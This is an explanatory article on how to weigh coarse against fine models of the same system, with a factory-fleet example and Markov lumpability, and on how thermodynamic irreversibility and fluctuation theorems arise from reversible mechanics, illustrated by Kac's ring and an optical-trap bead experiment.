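# When a Coarse Model and a Fine Model of the Same System Disagree: Which to Trust

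## What does it mean for a coarse and a fine model to disagree?

Most systems that scientists study have more than one useful description. A fine model describes a system by its parts or in high detail, while a coarse model uses only summary quantities. A physicist can model the gas in a cylinder as molecules, each with its own position and speed, or as one body with a temperature and a pressure. An economist can model individual households or total national output, and a hydrologist can follow water through thousands of small cells of a catchment or relate the river's flow to the rainfall. Often the two models give the same forecast, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. When the forecasts differ, someone who has to act on one of them needs a reason to prefer it.

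The philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024), describes the sciences as independent in their methods but under "mutual constraint", meaning that if two of them make conflicting predictions, at least one set of laws contains a falsehood. We can't tell from the conflict alone which set that is, how large the error is, or whether it matters for the question at hand.

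### One fleet, two descriptions

Suppose a factory runs a large fleet of machines, each of which is new, worn or broken. This condition is the machine's microstate. The maintenance office keeps a simpler log that records only whether each machine is working or broken, which is its macrostate. The coarse-graining map is the rule that assigns each microstate its macrostate. It assigns new and worn to "working", and broken to "broken". The log cannot change unless some machine changes, but a machine can go from new to worn without changing the log, because both microstates share a macrostate.

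Christian List, in another chapter of the volume Robertson and Wilson edited, treats a level of description as such a way of sorting possibilities into classes, and points out that one of two levels need not be higher than the other. For example, sorting the machines by manufacturer and sorting them by condition are both summaries, but neither is finer than the other. The terms "coarse" and "fine" make sense only when a map leads from one description to the other.

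The factory's engineers build the fine model from bench tests, in which a new machine has a 10% chance of breaking in a day and a worn one has a 50% chance. Half of the working machines are new and half are worn, so the model predicts that 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% of them will break. The maintenance office fits its coarse model to past records, which show that 37% of working machines break in a day. The records are right because power surges, which occur in the factory but not on the bench, break 10% of all machines each day, independently of their condition. A new machine therefore survives the day with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its real chance of breaking is 19%. A worn machine survives with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so its chance of breaking is 55%, and the average of the two is 37%.

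| Chance of breaking today | Fine model | Coarse model | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine drawn from the whole fleet | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| A machine that is visibly new | 10% | 37% | 19% |
| A machine that is visibly worn | 50% | 37% | 55% |

Which model is better depends on what the forecast is for. A manager should use the coarse model to order spare parts for the fleet, but the fine model when about to put one new machine on an urgent job. The fine forecast for that machine is 9 points too low, while the coarse one is 18 points too high.

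The manager can also do better than either model alone by combining them. According to the bench tests, 70% of the fleet should survive the day, but according to the records, only 63% does. If some extra hazard affects every machine equally, the fraction that survives it must be 63/70, or 90%. Applying that factor to a new machine gives a survival rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so the true breakage rate of 19%. This correction depends on the assumption that the hazard affects all machines equally. Suppose instead that the power supply were clean and the bench tests had been too gentle on worn machines, which broke at a rate of 64% in the factory. The fleet rate would still be 37%, but new machines would break at 10%, exactly as the fine model predicts, and the correction would make that prediction wrong.

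### Two routes to a prediction

To compare the models properly, we express their forecasts in the same terms, here the total number of machines broken by the end of the day. Suppose 1,000 machines are working, 500 new and 500 worn. The fine model predicts that 50 new machines and 250 worn ones will break, which we summarise as 300 broken. For the coarse model, we summarise first, recording only that 1,000 machines are working. It predicts that 37% of them, or 370, will break. The models disagree when summarising the fine model's forecast gives a different result from running the coarse model on the summarised starting state.

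Let f be one step of the fine model, g one step of the coarse model and c the coarse-graining map. The models agree if c(f(x)) = g(c(x)) for every starting state x. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) uses this condition to test whether a coarse description counts as a level in its own right. When the condition fails, the paper measures the disagreement as the largest gap between the two sides over the starting states of interest. For the factory, the worst case is an all-new fleet, where the two sides are 10% and 37%, a gap of 27 points. Refitting the coarse model reduces the worst gap but can't remove it. The best single rate is 30%, midway between the two bench figures, and it is still off by 20 points for an all-new or an all-worn fleet.

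In practice, the two models don't need to match exactly. In *The Geometry of Reduction*, Rosaler (2018) considers a ball modelled either by its centre of mass or by its microscopic constituents, whose detailed state determines the centre of mass. He requires the two predicted trajectories of the centre of mass to stay within twice the coarse model's known margin of error, for as long as that model tracks the real ball within that margin, and only for a restricted set of detailed states. The factor of two allows for the two models erring by up to the full margin in opposite directions. For a fine model that involves chance, *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory* (2015) relaxes the requirement further, so that the two models' predictions need to agree only approximately, and only with very high likelihood.

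If the factory has forty machines, chance alone typically moves the daily share that break down by about seven percentage points, so a day when 37% break down would be no evidence against a forecast of 30%. With 1,000 machines, chance typically moves it by about one and a half points, so the same gap needs an explanation.

### When the routes must meet

A coarse description has closure when the present macrostate alone fixes the probabilities of the next one, whatever the microstate. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, puts a version of this in terms of information: for predicting the coarse future, knowing the detailed past offers no advantage over knowing the coarse past. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, offers equilibrium thermodynamics and fluid dynamics as examples. A homelier one comes from Rosas, Geiger and colleagues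 (2024), in *Software in the natural world*. When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b and on nothing about the electrons in the transistors. (A stricter requirement, that the routes also meet after somebody intervenes on the system, belongs to the theory of causal abstraction.)

There is an exact test for Markov chains, a large class of random processes in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next. *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976) calls a chain lumpable under a given grouping of its states if the grouped process is also a Markov chain for every starting distribution, with transition probabilities that don't depend on that distribution. The book proves that a chain is lumpable exactly when, for any two groups A and B, every state in A has the same probability of moving into B.

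The condition is necessary because the chain may start in any single microstate. If two microstates in A had different chances of moving into B, the same macrostate would lead to two different forecasts. The condition is also sufficient because an average of equal numbers is that same number whatever the weights, so the mixture of microstates inside A does not affect the chance of moving into B. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out, in a more abstract setting, that if the two routes agree for a single step, they agree for any finite number of steps.

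Kemeny and Snell illustrate the theorem with the weather in the Land of Oz, where a day is nice, rainy or snowy. The chance of a nice day tomorrow is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so we can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" and still predict whether tomorrow will be nice or bad just as well. Merging nice days with snowy ones fails, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4. Whether the chain is closed therefore depends on which states are merged.

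The factory's log fails the test because new and worn machines share a macrostate but break at different rates, 10% and 50% on the bench and 19% and 55% in reality. Atay and colleagues measure this kind of failure by how much information the microstate adds about the next macrostate once the present macrostate is known. For the real fleet, that is about a tenth of a bit per machine per day. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and the log-keeper's total uncertainty about a working machine is 0.95 bits.

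*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) treats it as well known that merging states typically destroys the Markov property. Symmetry can preserve it. If half the machines are red and half blue, and swapping the colours changes no probability, the log can ignore colour and keep the property. Rosas proves a general result of this kind and tests it on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, with 400 artificial neurons that store the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries he derived from the symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random summaries of the same size.

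Without closure, the coarse process has memory. Suppose that new machines do not wear overnight and nobody repairs or replaces anything. On the first day, 37% of the half-and-half fleet breaks. About 64% of the survivors are new, so only 32% of the remaining machines break on the second day. Each survivor is still logged as "working", but the right forecast has changed and now depends on how long a machine has been running. Lost detail can also appear as randomness. If a hidden crack determined the exact day on which each machine fails, breakdowns would still look like chance to anyone who had only the log. Atay and colleagues note that averaging can also remove randomness. In a fleet of 10,000 machines, the share that breaks on the first day will rarely differ from 37% by more than a percentage point, although no one can predict whether a particular machine will break.

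A coarse model without closure may still be right from particular starting points. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* distinguishes strong lumpability, which holds from every starting distribution, from weak lumpability, which need hold from only one. Under the same simplification, a fleet that starts entirely new breaks at 19% every day, and a two-state log with that rate describes it perfectly. The 37% rule also keeps working for the mixed fleet if the owner restores the half-and-half mix every morning. In both cases, the coarse model is accurate until the mix changes.

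Closure also doesn't guarantee that either model is accurate. Suppose new and worn machines had both broken at 30% on the bench. The log would then be closed, and a coarse model derived from the fine one would also give 30%. With the surges, the fleet would still break at 37%, so both models would be wrong. Agreement between two models is evidence about the world only to the extent that they could have gone wrong separately.

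### Where a disagreement can come from

In the factory example, the gap between 30% and 37% has one cause by design. Someone who saw only the two numbers would have to consider at least six kinds of cause.

The coarse model may have lost a detail that matters. This is the failure of closure, and it accounts for the 18-point error in the forecast for a new machine.

The fine model may be missing something, as it is missing the surges here. A fine model includes only the parts and rules that somebody put in it, and modeling those parts in more detail doesn't add what was left out.

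The inputs may be wrong. If the engineers had miscounted and only 32.5% of the machines were new, the bench figures would give exactly 37% for the fleet without any surges. An error in a measured rate has the same effect, as we saw with the 64% figure for worn machines.

The disagreement may come from an error of computation. If the engineers simulate 100 machines instead of doing the sum, their answer will typically be about four points above or below 30%. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) separates this kind of error from the others by distinguishing verification, the check of how accurately a computation solves the model's equations, from validation, the check of how accurately the model represents reality.

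The models may disagree because the translation between levels is faulty. On the bench, "broken" may mean that the motor will not turn, while in the log it may mean that an operator called for a repair. The two models then predict different things under the same name. Philosophers call statements that connect the terms of two theories "bridge laws". The standard example links the temperature of a gas to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (Rosaler 2013) relays the old difficulty that an experiment tests the fine theory and the bridge law together, so a failed prediction does not by itself show which is at fault.

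Finally, someone may be using a model outside the range in which it was tested. For example, the bench may be in a cool laboratory while the fleet is in a hot hall. The coarse model is no safer, because its 37% comes from a half-new fleet and would be 18 points too low for an all-worn one. According to *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014), passing the usual check of a model's outputs against observations implies nothing about quantities that nobody observed, or about conditions beyond the range of the observations.

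These causes can occur together, and they can cancel. They also need different remedies, so it helps to rule out the easily checked ones early. *Verification and Validation* (2021), a paper on simulating turbulence, splits a simulation's total error into input error, numerical error and modelling error. It estimates the modelling error as the gap between simulation and experiment, with uncertainty from the inputs, the numerics and the measurements. If a miscount of the fleet could shift the 30% forecast by two points, and chance could shift the records by one and a half, some of a seven-point gap still comes from the model itself. But if the counted share of new machines could be off by twenty percentage points, which would shift the forecast by eight points, the miscount alone could explain the whole gap.

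### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Once the cheap explanations are gone, two or three candidates usually remain, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh them against new evidence. It uses three probabilities. The prior is the probability that a hypothesis has before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, and the rule is

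P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence).

The denominator is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses under consideration. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose the manager has two remaining explanations for the gap. Either surges break 10% of all machines, or the bench test put too little stress on worn machines, whose true breakdown rate is 64%. Both explanations predict 37% for the fleet, so more fleet records like the first day's can't distinguish them. Records of new machines alone can, because new machines break at 19% under the surge explanation and 10% under the other. The manager watches 20 new machines for a day, and four break. The likelihood of exactly four breakdowns is 0.217 with surges and 0.090 without. If the manager thought the two explanations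 equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability of surges is 0.217 / (0.217 + 0.090), or about 71%.

A manager who had good reason to trust the power supply, and started with a 10% prior for surges, would end at 21% on the same evidence. This large difference shrinks as data accumulate. If 19 out of 100 new machines break, the first manager reaches about 97% and the second about 81%.

The rule divides belief only among hypotheses that someone has written down. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) recommends starting with priors that express expert knowledge and using the rule to update them on data, but concedes that model structure error, the difference between the model and reality, is hard to express this way. A manager who never thought of surges would have given them no prior probability, so their posterior probability would have stayed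 at zero however many machines broke.

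## How can irreversible heat flow follow from reversible mechanics?

A cup of coffee cools to room temperature, and nobody has seen one warm up again by drawing heat from the air. The second law of thermodynamics generalizes this. In Frigg's rough statement of the law (*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, 2008), an isolated system cannot leave equilibrium, the state in which its temperature, pressure and other summary quantities have stopped changing. Physicists also state the law in terms of entropy, which never falls in an isolated system and is highest at equilibrium. A body that gives up heat Q at temperature T loses entropy Q/T. If 1,000 joules pass from coffee at 350 kelvin to air at 290 kelvin, the coffee loses 2.86 joules per kelvin and the air gains 3.45, so the total rises by 0.59. The opposite flow would lower the total by the same amount,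 which the law forbids.

In the fine model, the coffee and the air are molecules that obey Newton's laws, which have no preferred direction in time. A film of two molecules colliding, run backwards, shows another collision that obeys the same laws, and so does a film of 10²⁵ molecules. Frigg's example is a gas confined to the left half of a box by a partition. When someone removes the partition, the gas spreads through the whole box. Thermodynamics rules out its return to the left half, even though the laws of motion allow it.

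### Boltzmann's H-theorem

In 1872 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann tried to derive the one-way law from the motion of molecules. He described a gas by a function f, the density of molecules at each position and velocity. This is already a coarse description, because it records how many molecules have a given velocity but not which ones. His equation for how f changes is

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = Q(f, f).

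The left side describes molecules in free flight. The term Q describes collisions, adding those that give a molecule velocity v and subtracting those that change a molecule's velocity from v to something else. Suppose molecules with velocities v and w collide and end up with velocities v′ and w′. Boltzmann assumed that the rate of such collisions is proportional to a = f(v)f(w), and that the rate of collisions turning v′ and w′ back into v and w is proportional to b = f(v′)f(w′), with the same constant. If a is larger than b, more pairs lose the velocities v and w than gain them, so the difference between a and b shrinks.

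He then defined H as the integral of f log f, which is proportional to negative entropy. Each kind of collision changes H at a rate proportional to −(a − b)(log a − log b). The logarithm of a larger number is larger, so the two brackets always have the same sign and H can never rise. Collisions stop lowering H only when a = b for every possible collision, which happens when the velocities follow the bell-shaped distribution of a gas at equilibrium. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) sets out this proof of the H-theorem.

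The theorem doesn't prove the second law from mechanics alone, because the product f(v)f(w) is correct only under an added assumption called molecular chaos. Molecules about to collide must be uncorrelated, so that the velocity of one carries no information about the velocity of the other. This can hold before a collision but not after one, because the collision correlates the two velocities. Boltzmann had to assume it for all times, according to *Irreversibility and randomness* (Dekkers and Landsman, 2025).

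A toy model by the mathematician Mark Kac, which Dekkers and Landsman also use, shows the role of the assumption clearly. A ring has 1,000 sites, each holding a white ball, and 100 of the gaps between neighbouring sites are marked at random. At every tick, each ball moves one site clockwise, and any ball that crosses a marked gap switches between white and black. Once the marks are placed, the motion is deterministic, and running the ring anticlockwise undoes it exactly.

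A coarse description of the ring records only the number of white balls. If we assume, in the spirit of Boltzmann, that a ball's colour is unrelated to whether a marked gap lies ahead of it, then a tenth of the balls of each colour change at every tick. The white count therefore falls from 1,000 to 900, 820, 756 and on towards 500. For most placements of the marks, the true count stays close to this forecast until the ring has nearly completed a full turn.

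### Two objections

The physicist Josef Loschmidt published the best-known criticism of Boltzmann's theory in 1876. It runs as follows.

1. Take a gas whose entropy rises between noon and one o'clock.
2. At one o'clock, reverse the velocity of every molecule. This leaves the entropy unchanged, because H does not depend on which way the molecules are heading.
3. By Newton's laws, the molecules now retrace their paths. At two o'clock they are back in their noon positions, and the entropy has fallen to its noon value.
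4. So for every lawful motion that raises entropy, there is another that lowers it, and no theorem based on mechanics alone can prove that entropy always rises.

Kac's ring shows that Boltzmann's proof fails at the assumption that molecules about to collide are uncorrelated. After one tick, the 100 black balls are exactly the ones that have just crossed a marked gap. If we now run the ring anticlockwise, every black ball has a marked gap ahead of it and no white ball does. The next tick therefore makes all 1,000 balls white, whereas the coarse rule predicts 820. Reversing the motion of a gas has the same effect, because molecules that have just collided, and are therefore correlated, become molecules about to collide. Dekkers and Landsman trace this answer to the physicist Harold Grad, who pointed out in 1958 that the pairs that violate the assumption are a negligible set until the reversal,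 after which they determine the whole course of f.

Twenty years after Loschmidt, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo based another objection on a theorem by Henri Poincaré.

1. Represent each possible microstate of an isolated gas in a box by a point in an abstract space of positions and velocities. The box and the energy are finite, so the available points fill a finite volume.
2. Take a small region of points around the gas's starting state. As time passes, the region moves and changes shape, but under Newton's laws it keeps its volume.
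3. Mark where the region is once an hour. Infinitely many regions of equal volume can't fit into a finite volume without overlapping, so some two of them overlap, say those at hours 5 and 12.
4. Run both back by five hours. The region at hour 7 then overlaps the region at the start, which means that some of the starting states have come back close to where they began. A refinement of the argument shows that almost all of them eventually do.
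5. A gas that starts in the left half of its box will therefore almost certainly return there, and its entropy will fall again.

The ring also returns to its starting state. After 1,000 ticks, each ball has crossed all 100 marked gaps and changed colour 100 times. Because 100 is even, all the balls are white again, whereas the coarse rule predicts 500 white balls.

### Overwhelming odds

Starting in 1877, Boltzmann developed an answer that made the second law a statement about probability. Frigg gives the modern version of his definition, in which the entropy of a macrostate is a constant times the logarithm of the volume of microstates that share it. Equilibrium is the macrostate with the largest volume.

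If 100 molecules are each equally likely to be in either half of a box, the chance that all of them are in the left half is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. There is only one way to put every molecule on the left, but about 10²⁹ ways to put 50 on each side, and about 96% of all arrangements have between 40 and 60 on the left. A litre of air has about 2.7 × 10²² molecules, and the chance of finding them all on the left is one in a number with about 8 × 10²¹ digits.

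Smaller departures from an even split are common, but they matter less as the system grows, because typical fluctuations grow only as the square root of the number of molecules. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) points out that they therefore become negligible relative to the totals only in the limit of an infinite system. With 100 molecules, the number on the left typically varies by 5% of the total. For the litre of air, it varies by about three parts in a trillion.

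Loschmidt's reversed states therefore exist, but they are a tiny share of the microstates that look the same macroscopically. Zermelo's returns also happen, but they take a long time. Suppose the molecules take up a new arrangement a thousand times a second. Ten molecules will all be on the left about once a second. A hundred will all be there about once every 4 × 10¹⁹ years, which is about three billion times the age of the universe. The return described by Poincaré's theorem, in which every molecule comes back to nearly its original position and velocity, takes far longer. Kac's ring returns so soon only because its balls move in lockstep.

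In place of the strict law, Frigg states what he calls Boltzmann's Law: if a system's entropy is now far below its maximum, it is highly probable that the entropy at any later time will be no lower. (For small systems, later results called fluctuation theorems give exact relations between the odds of a rise and of a fall.)

This reply is incomplete because counting shows that the gas is spread out in most microstates, but not that it will reach one of them. If all the molecules started in the left half of the box and bounced straight up and down, the gas would never spread. The first problem Frigg lists for Boltzmann's approach is how to connect the counting to the dynamics.

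### Why was entropy lower in the past?

The counting argument can also give the wrong answer about the past. Suppose a Kac ring has 900 white balls and 100 black ones, and you know nothing of its history. In most such arrangements, about a tenth of the balls of each colour have a marked gap ahead, so about 820 balls should be white at the next tick. But about a tenth of each colour also have a marked gap behind them, so the same reasoning implies that about 820 balls were white one tick ago, when the ring we started with actually had 1,000.

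The same is true of a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water. Most of the microstates that fit what we see lead to a smaller cube in ten minutes, but most also came from a smaller cube ten minutes ago. Counting microstates alone would therefore wrongly imply that the cube grew by itself out of lukewarm water. Grad concluded, as Dekkers and Landsman quote him, that H can only decrease "no matter which direction in time we look" from a state chosen without regard to its history.

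The usual remedy is to add the Past Hypothesis, the philosopher David Albert's name for the claim that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. We then count only the microstates that fit both that beginning and the glass as we see it now. Among those, the ice cube is far more likely to have come from a freezer than to have formed in the glass.

The philosopher John Earman objected in 2006 that the Boltzmann entropy of the early universe has no clear definition in general relativity, which would leave the hypothesis without definite content. Other critics doubt that a condition on the whole universe implies anything about one glass of water.

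A low-entropy start is also not enough. Halfway through Loschmidt's reversal, the gas has low entropy, and its entropy is about to fall further because the molecules carry the right correlations. Deriving Boltzmann's equation also requires assuming that the molecules start out independent of each other. Dekkers and Landsman call justifying that assumption a major open problem. They see little or no connection between the assumption and the Past Hypothesis, which seems right because the hypothesis fixes only the macrostate, and the molecules' independence is a property of the microstate.

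### From hard spheres to fluid equations

Mathematicians have since shown that it is enough to assume independence once, at the start. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that a gas of hard spheres that start out independent follows Boltzmann's equation, but only for a fraction of the average time between two collisions of the same molecule. In ordinary air that is less than a billionth of a second. Over longer periods, molecules meet again, directly or through others they have both hit, which can make them no longer independent. Kenig (2026) describes these repeated encounters in *On particles and waves* as the obstacle that stopped progress for decades.

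Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) overcame it in *Hilbert's sixth problem*. The title refers to a challenge David Hilbert set in 1900, part of which was to derive the laws of fluids from the motion of atoms. Their fine model consists of N identical hard spheres of diameter ε that collide without losing energy in a two- or three-dimensional box. A sphere that leaves the box on one side re-enters on the other. The spheres' starting positions and velocities are random and independent, except that no two spheres may overlap. The theorem also requires Boltzmann's equation to have a well-behaved solution throughout the period it covers.

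The derivation then takes two limits. In the first, the number of spheres N goes to infinity and their diameter ε goes to zero, while the collision rate α = Nε² (in three dimensions) stays fixed. Halving the diameter therefore requires four times as many spheres, but they fill half as much of the box, because their total volume is proportional to Nε³. In this limit, the gas follows Boltzmann's equation for as long as the equation's well-behaved solution lasts.

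Then α goes to infinity. Molecules collide so often that each small region settles into its own local equilibrium, and its density, velocity and temperature follow fluid equations. Depending on the initial state of the gas, these are the compressible Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include viscosity and the flow of heat from warmer places to cooler ones. Irreversible heat flow therefore follows from reversible mechanics, given the right initial state and limits.

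Bodineau and colleagues explain how the proof of the first limit deals with repeated encounters. The proof divides time into short steps. At each step, it separates the molecules that are still independent, which follow Boltzmann's equation, from the correlated remainder, and keeps tracking only the remainder. Two molecules with a shared past must be aimed very precisely to meet again, so each such loop in a collision history reduces that history's probability by a factor of some power of ε. Each loop also increases the number of possible histories, but only by a factor of some power of log(1/ε). As ε shrinks, the drop in probability outweighs the increase in the number of histories.

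Researchers disagree about whether the theorem explains irreversibility. Deng and colleagues suggest that it could be seen as justifying how an irreversible theory emerges from a reversible one. *The Hidden Second Law of Thermodynamics behind the Boltzmann-Grad Limit* (2026) argues that the second law is already present when one sets up the first limit, so the derivation does not generate it. Dekkers and Landsman seem to have the best answer. If one starts from the same independent molecules and runs time backwards, Boltzmann's equation holds in that direction too, with entropy rising towards the past. The theorem shows that the two models are compatible, but the arrow of time comes from placing the independent state at the beginning.

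### Which fluids does the proof cover?

Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, objects that the proof covers only dilute gases. The spheres occupy a vanishing share of the box, so the resulting equations describe a rescaled gas, not a liquid, whose molecules are crowded together and attract each other. Gao adds that molecular chaos breaks down in dense fluids, and concludes that the argument is circular because it applies an equation for dilute gases where it fails.

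The point about scope is correct, and specialists make it too. Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, call the result a landmark but note that it yields the Euler equations of a perfect gas, whose pressure is density times temperature in suitable units. In a real fluid, the pressure also depends on the forces between molecules. Nobody has rigorously derived the equations of real fluids directly from particles, except in special cases such as hard rods on a line, or with random noise added to the motion.

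The charge of circularity is weaker. The spheres would eventually overfill the box if α grew while their size stayed fixed, but Deng and colleagues shrink them first, or let α grow so slowly that the fraction of the box that the spheres occupy still goes to zero. Gao accepts that molecular chaos holds in such a gas.

Even for gases, when the two limits are taken together, the theorem requires α to stay well below the square root of log|log ε|, with ε measured as a fraction of the box's width. For air molecules in a box one metre wide, that square root is about 1.8, while α is in the millions. The theorem describes the limit and does not bound the error of a forecast for a real room, where trust in the fluid equations still depends on experiment.

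A later paper, *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (2026), aims to extend the result from hard spheres to molecules that interact over a short distance, though still in a rarefied gas. Bodineau and colleagues describe the physically more realistic case of forces with no cut-off distance as fully open. The theorem also does not cover shock waves, because the solutions there are not smooth enough.

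None of this is a reason to expect a litre of air to gather in one half of its container. The second law is the model to trust for that forecast, although it is false if taken literally. Mechanics correctly allows for exceptions, and we can use it to work out that they occur in systems of few molecules, over immensely long times, or in a gas whose molecules someone has correlated in just the right way. In the terms used for the factory fleet, the two routes to a prediction meet for nearly every starting microstate, but not all.

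## How often does a small system run against the second law?

Boltzmann's counting gives the odds that a gas left to itself will run against the second law, but not the odds for a system that something keeps pushing, such as a particle dragged through water. Formulas for the odds in driven systems, called fluctuation theorems, came into wide use in the 1990s. Cuneo, Jakšić and colleagues (2026), in *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?*, trace them to computer simulations of sheared fluids by Denis Evans, E.G.D. Cohen and Gary Morriss. Bochkov and Kuzovlev had derived a closely related formula in 1977, but it went largely unnoticed.

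### Entropy along a single path

Suppose a molecular motor walks around a circular track. It is equally likely to start anywhere, and each step is clockwise with probability 0.6 and anticlockwise with probability 0.4. A run of three clockwise steps and then one anticlockwise step has probability 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.0864. Played backwards, this run becomes one clockwise step and then three anticlockwise steps, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4³ = 0.0384. The original run is 2.25 times as likely as its reversal.

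The entropy production of a single path is the natural logarithm of this ratio, in units of Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Here it is 0.81k. A path that is less likely than its reversal has negative entropy production, meaning it consumes entropy.

The fluctuation theorem follows in a few steps.

1. Write P(x) for the probability of a path x and x* for its reversal. The entropy production is S(x) = ln[P(x)/P(x*)].
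2. Reversing a path twice restores it, so S(x*) = −S(x). The reversals of the paths that produce an amount S are therefore exactly the paths that consume S.
3. By the definition in step 1, each path that produces S is e^S times as likely as its reversal.
4. Adding up all the paths that produce S gives

P(S)/P(−S) = e^S.

After four steps, the motor is two steps clockwise of where it started in 34.56% of runs and two steps anticlockwise in 15.36%. The ratio is again 2.25, or e^0.81.

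This result bears on the second law only if S can be shown to be thermodynamic entropy. One test case is a bead in water, held in an optical trap, which is a focused laser beam that pulls the bead towards its centre like a spring. Everything starts in equilibrium at temperature T, and then the trap moves at a steady speed. *Experimental study of the fluctuation theorem in a nonequilibrium steady state* (Wang, Reid and colleagues, 2005) derives S for this case from Newton's laws. The starting microstate fixes the whole path, so the path is as probable as its start, and in equilibrium a microstate of energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT). The reversed path starts from the final microstate with all velocities reversed, which has energy E + W, where W is the work the moving trap has done. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^(W/kT), so S = W/kT. (The trap moves the other way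 in the reversed run, but left and right are equivalent here.) If all the work ends up as heat in the water, the water gains entropy W/T, which is the same quantity in ordinary units.

Some of the work may stay in the bead as potential or kinetic energy, so the heat that reaches the water can differ from W. Narayan and Dhar point out in *Reexamination of experimental tests of the fluctuation theorem* that work and heat both give reasonable measures of entropy for a single bead, but only the measure based on work obeys the theorem. The bead's energy is rarely large, but it is large often enough that the formula fails for heat.

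### Why the average is never negative

The second law still holds on average. In the average entropy production, each positive amount S can be paired with −S, and the pair contributes S × P(S) − S × P(−S). By the theorem, this equals S(1 − e^(−S))P(S), which can't be negative, so the average can't be negative either. The motor produces 0.32 units of entropy on average in a four-step run, although 18% of such runs consume entropy.

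The theorem also limits how often a run can consume a large amount of entropy. Multiplying each path's probability by e^(−S) gives the probability of the reversed path, and those probabilities add up to one, so the average of e^(−S) is exactly 1. If more than a fraction e^(−10) of runs consumed 10 units or more (S ≤ −10), those runs alone would push the average above 1. So at most one run in 22,000 can consume that much.

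Sevick, Prabhakar and colleagues (2007) go further and say the theorem quantitatively resolves the old puzzle of how reversible mechanics produces irreversible behaviour. That seems too strong, because the derivation assumes that each run starts in equilibrium, and the same reasoning applied to runs that end in equilibrium would give the opposite sign. The direction of time comes from the initial condition, as it does for the gas of hard spheres.

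### Four versions of the theorem

The best-known results differ in what they compare and in how the runs begin. In the table, ΔF is the change in free energy, which is the minimum average work needed to take a system from one equilibrium state to another at constant temperature.

| Result | Starting state | Relation | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans–Searles | Equilibrium, or another known state that is symmetric under time reversal | P(S)/P(−S) = e^S | Runs of any duration |
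| Gallavotti–Cohen | A steady state away from equilibrium | The same ratio, as a limit | Long runs of sufficiently chaotic systems |
| Crooks | One equilibrium state for a process, another for its reversal | P_forward(W)/P_reverse(−W) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT) | Processes of any speed |
| Jarzynski | One equilibrium state | Average of e^(−W/kT) = e^(−ΔF/kT) | Processes of any speed |

In *Fluctuation theorems for stochastic dynamics*, Harris and Schütz derive all of these theorems from one time-reversal relation. Jarzynski's equality, for example, follows from Crooks's theorem by averaging over all values of the work. Whether the steady-state theorem requires long runs depends partly on what one measures. When Wang and colleagues (2005) used an exact expression for S for a steadily dragged bead, the ratio held for short runs too.

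Jarzynski's equality lets an experimenter calculate an equilibrium property, such as free energy, from processes that are far from equilibrium. Carlos Bustamante's group in Berkeley pulled a folded RNA molecule open about 300 times and measured the work, which varied from pull to pull. According to Sevick and colleagues, the equality gave the free energy to within about kT.

### The Gaussian case

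If the entropy production follows a bell curve, the theorem leaves only one number free. Let the mean be m and the variance v. Then

ln[P(S)/P(−S)] = [(S + m)² − (S − m)²]/(2v) = 2mS/v.

The theorem requires this to equal S, so v = 2m. The standard deviation therefore grows only as the square root of the mean. Zero lies √(m/2) standard deviations below the mean, which determines the share of runs that consume entropy. That share is 24% for a mean of 1, about 1.3% for a mean of 10, and about 8 in 10¹³ for a mean of 100.

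The share of runs that consume entropy is different for other distributions, because the theorem fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of S and −S. *Bounds for Apparent Second-Law Violations in Quantum Trajectories* (Salazar, 2026) uses a known lower limit on this share that holds for every distribution obeying the theorem. For a mean of 1, at least 17.6% of runs must consume entropy, provided that none produces exactly zero. For a mean of 10, the minimum is about one run in 22,000, far below the Gaussian figure.

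### A bead dragged through water

In 2002 G. M. Wang and colleagues at the Australian National University and Griffith University tested the theorem on a real bead. Physics Today's *The Unusual Thermodynamics of Microscopic Systems* (2002) describes the set-up. A latex bead 6.3 micrometres across settled into equilibrium in an optical trap. The team then moved the water vessel past the fixed trap at 1.25 micrometres per second, equivalent to dragging the trap through still water. They recorded the bead's position 100 times a second for ten seconds. From these positions they calculated the trap's force on the bead and the work done up to each moment.

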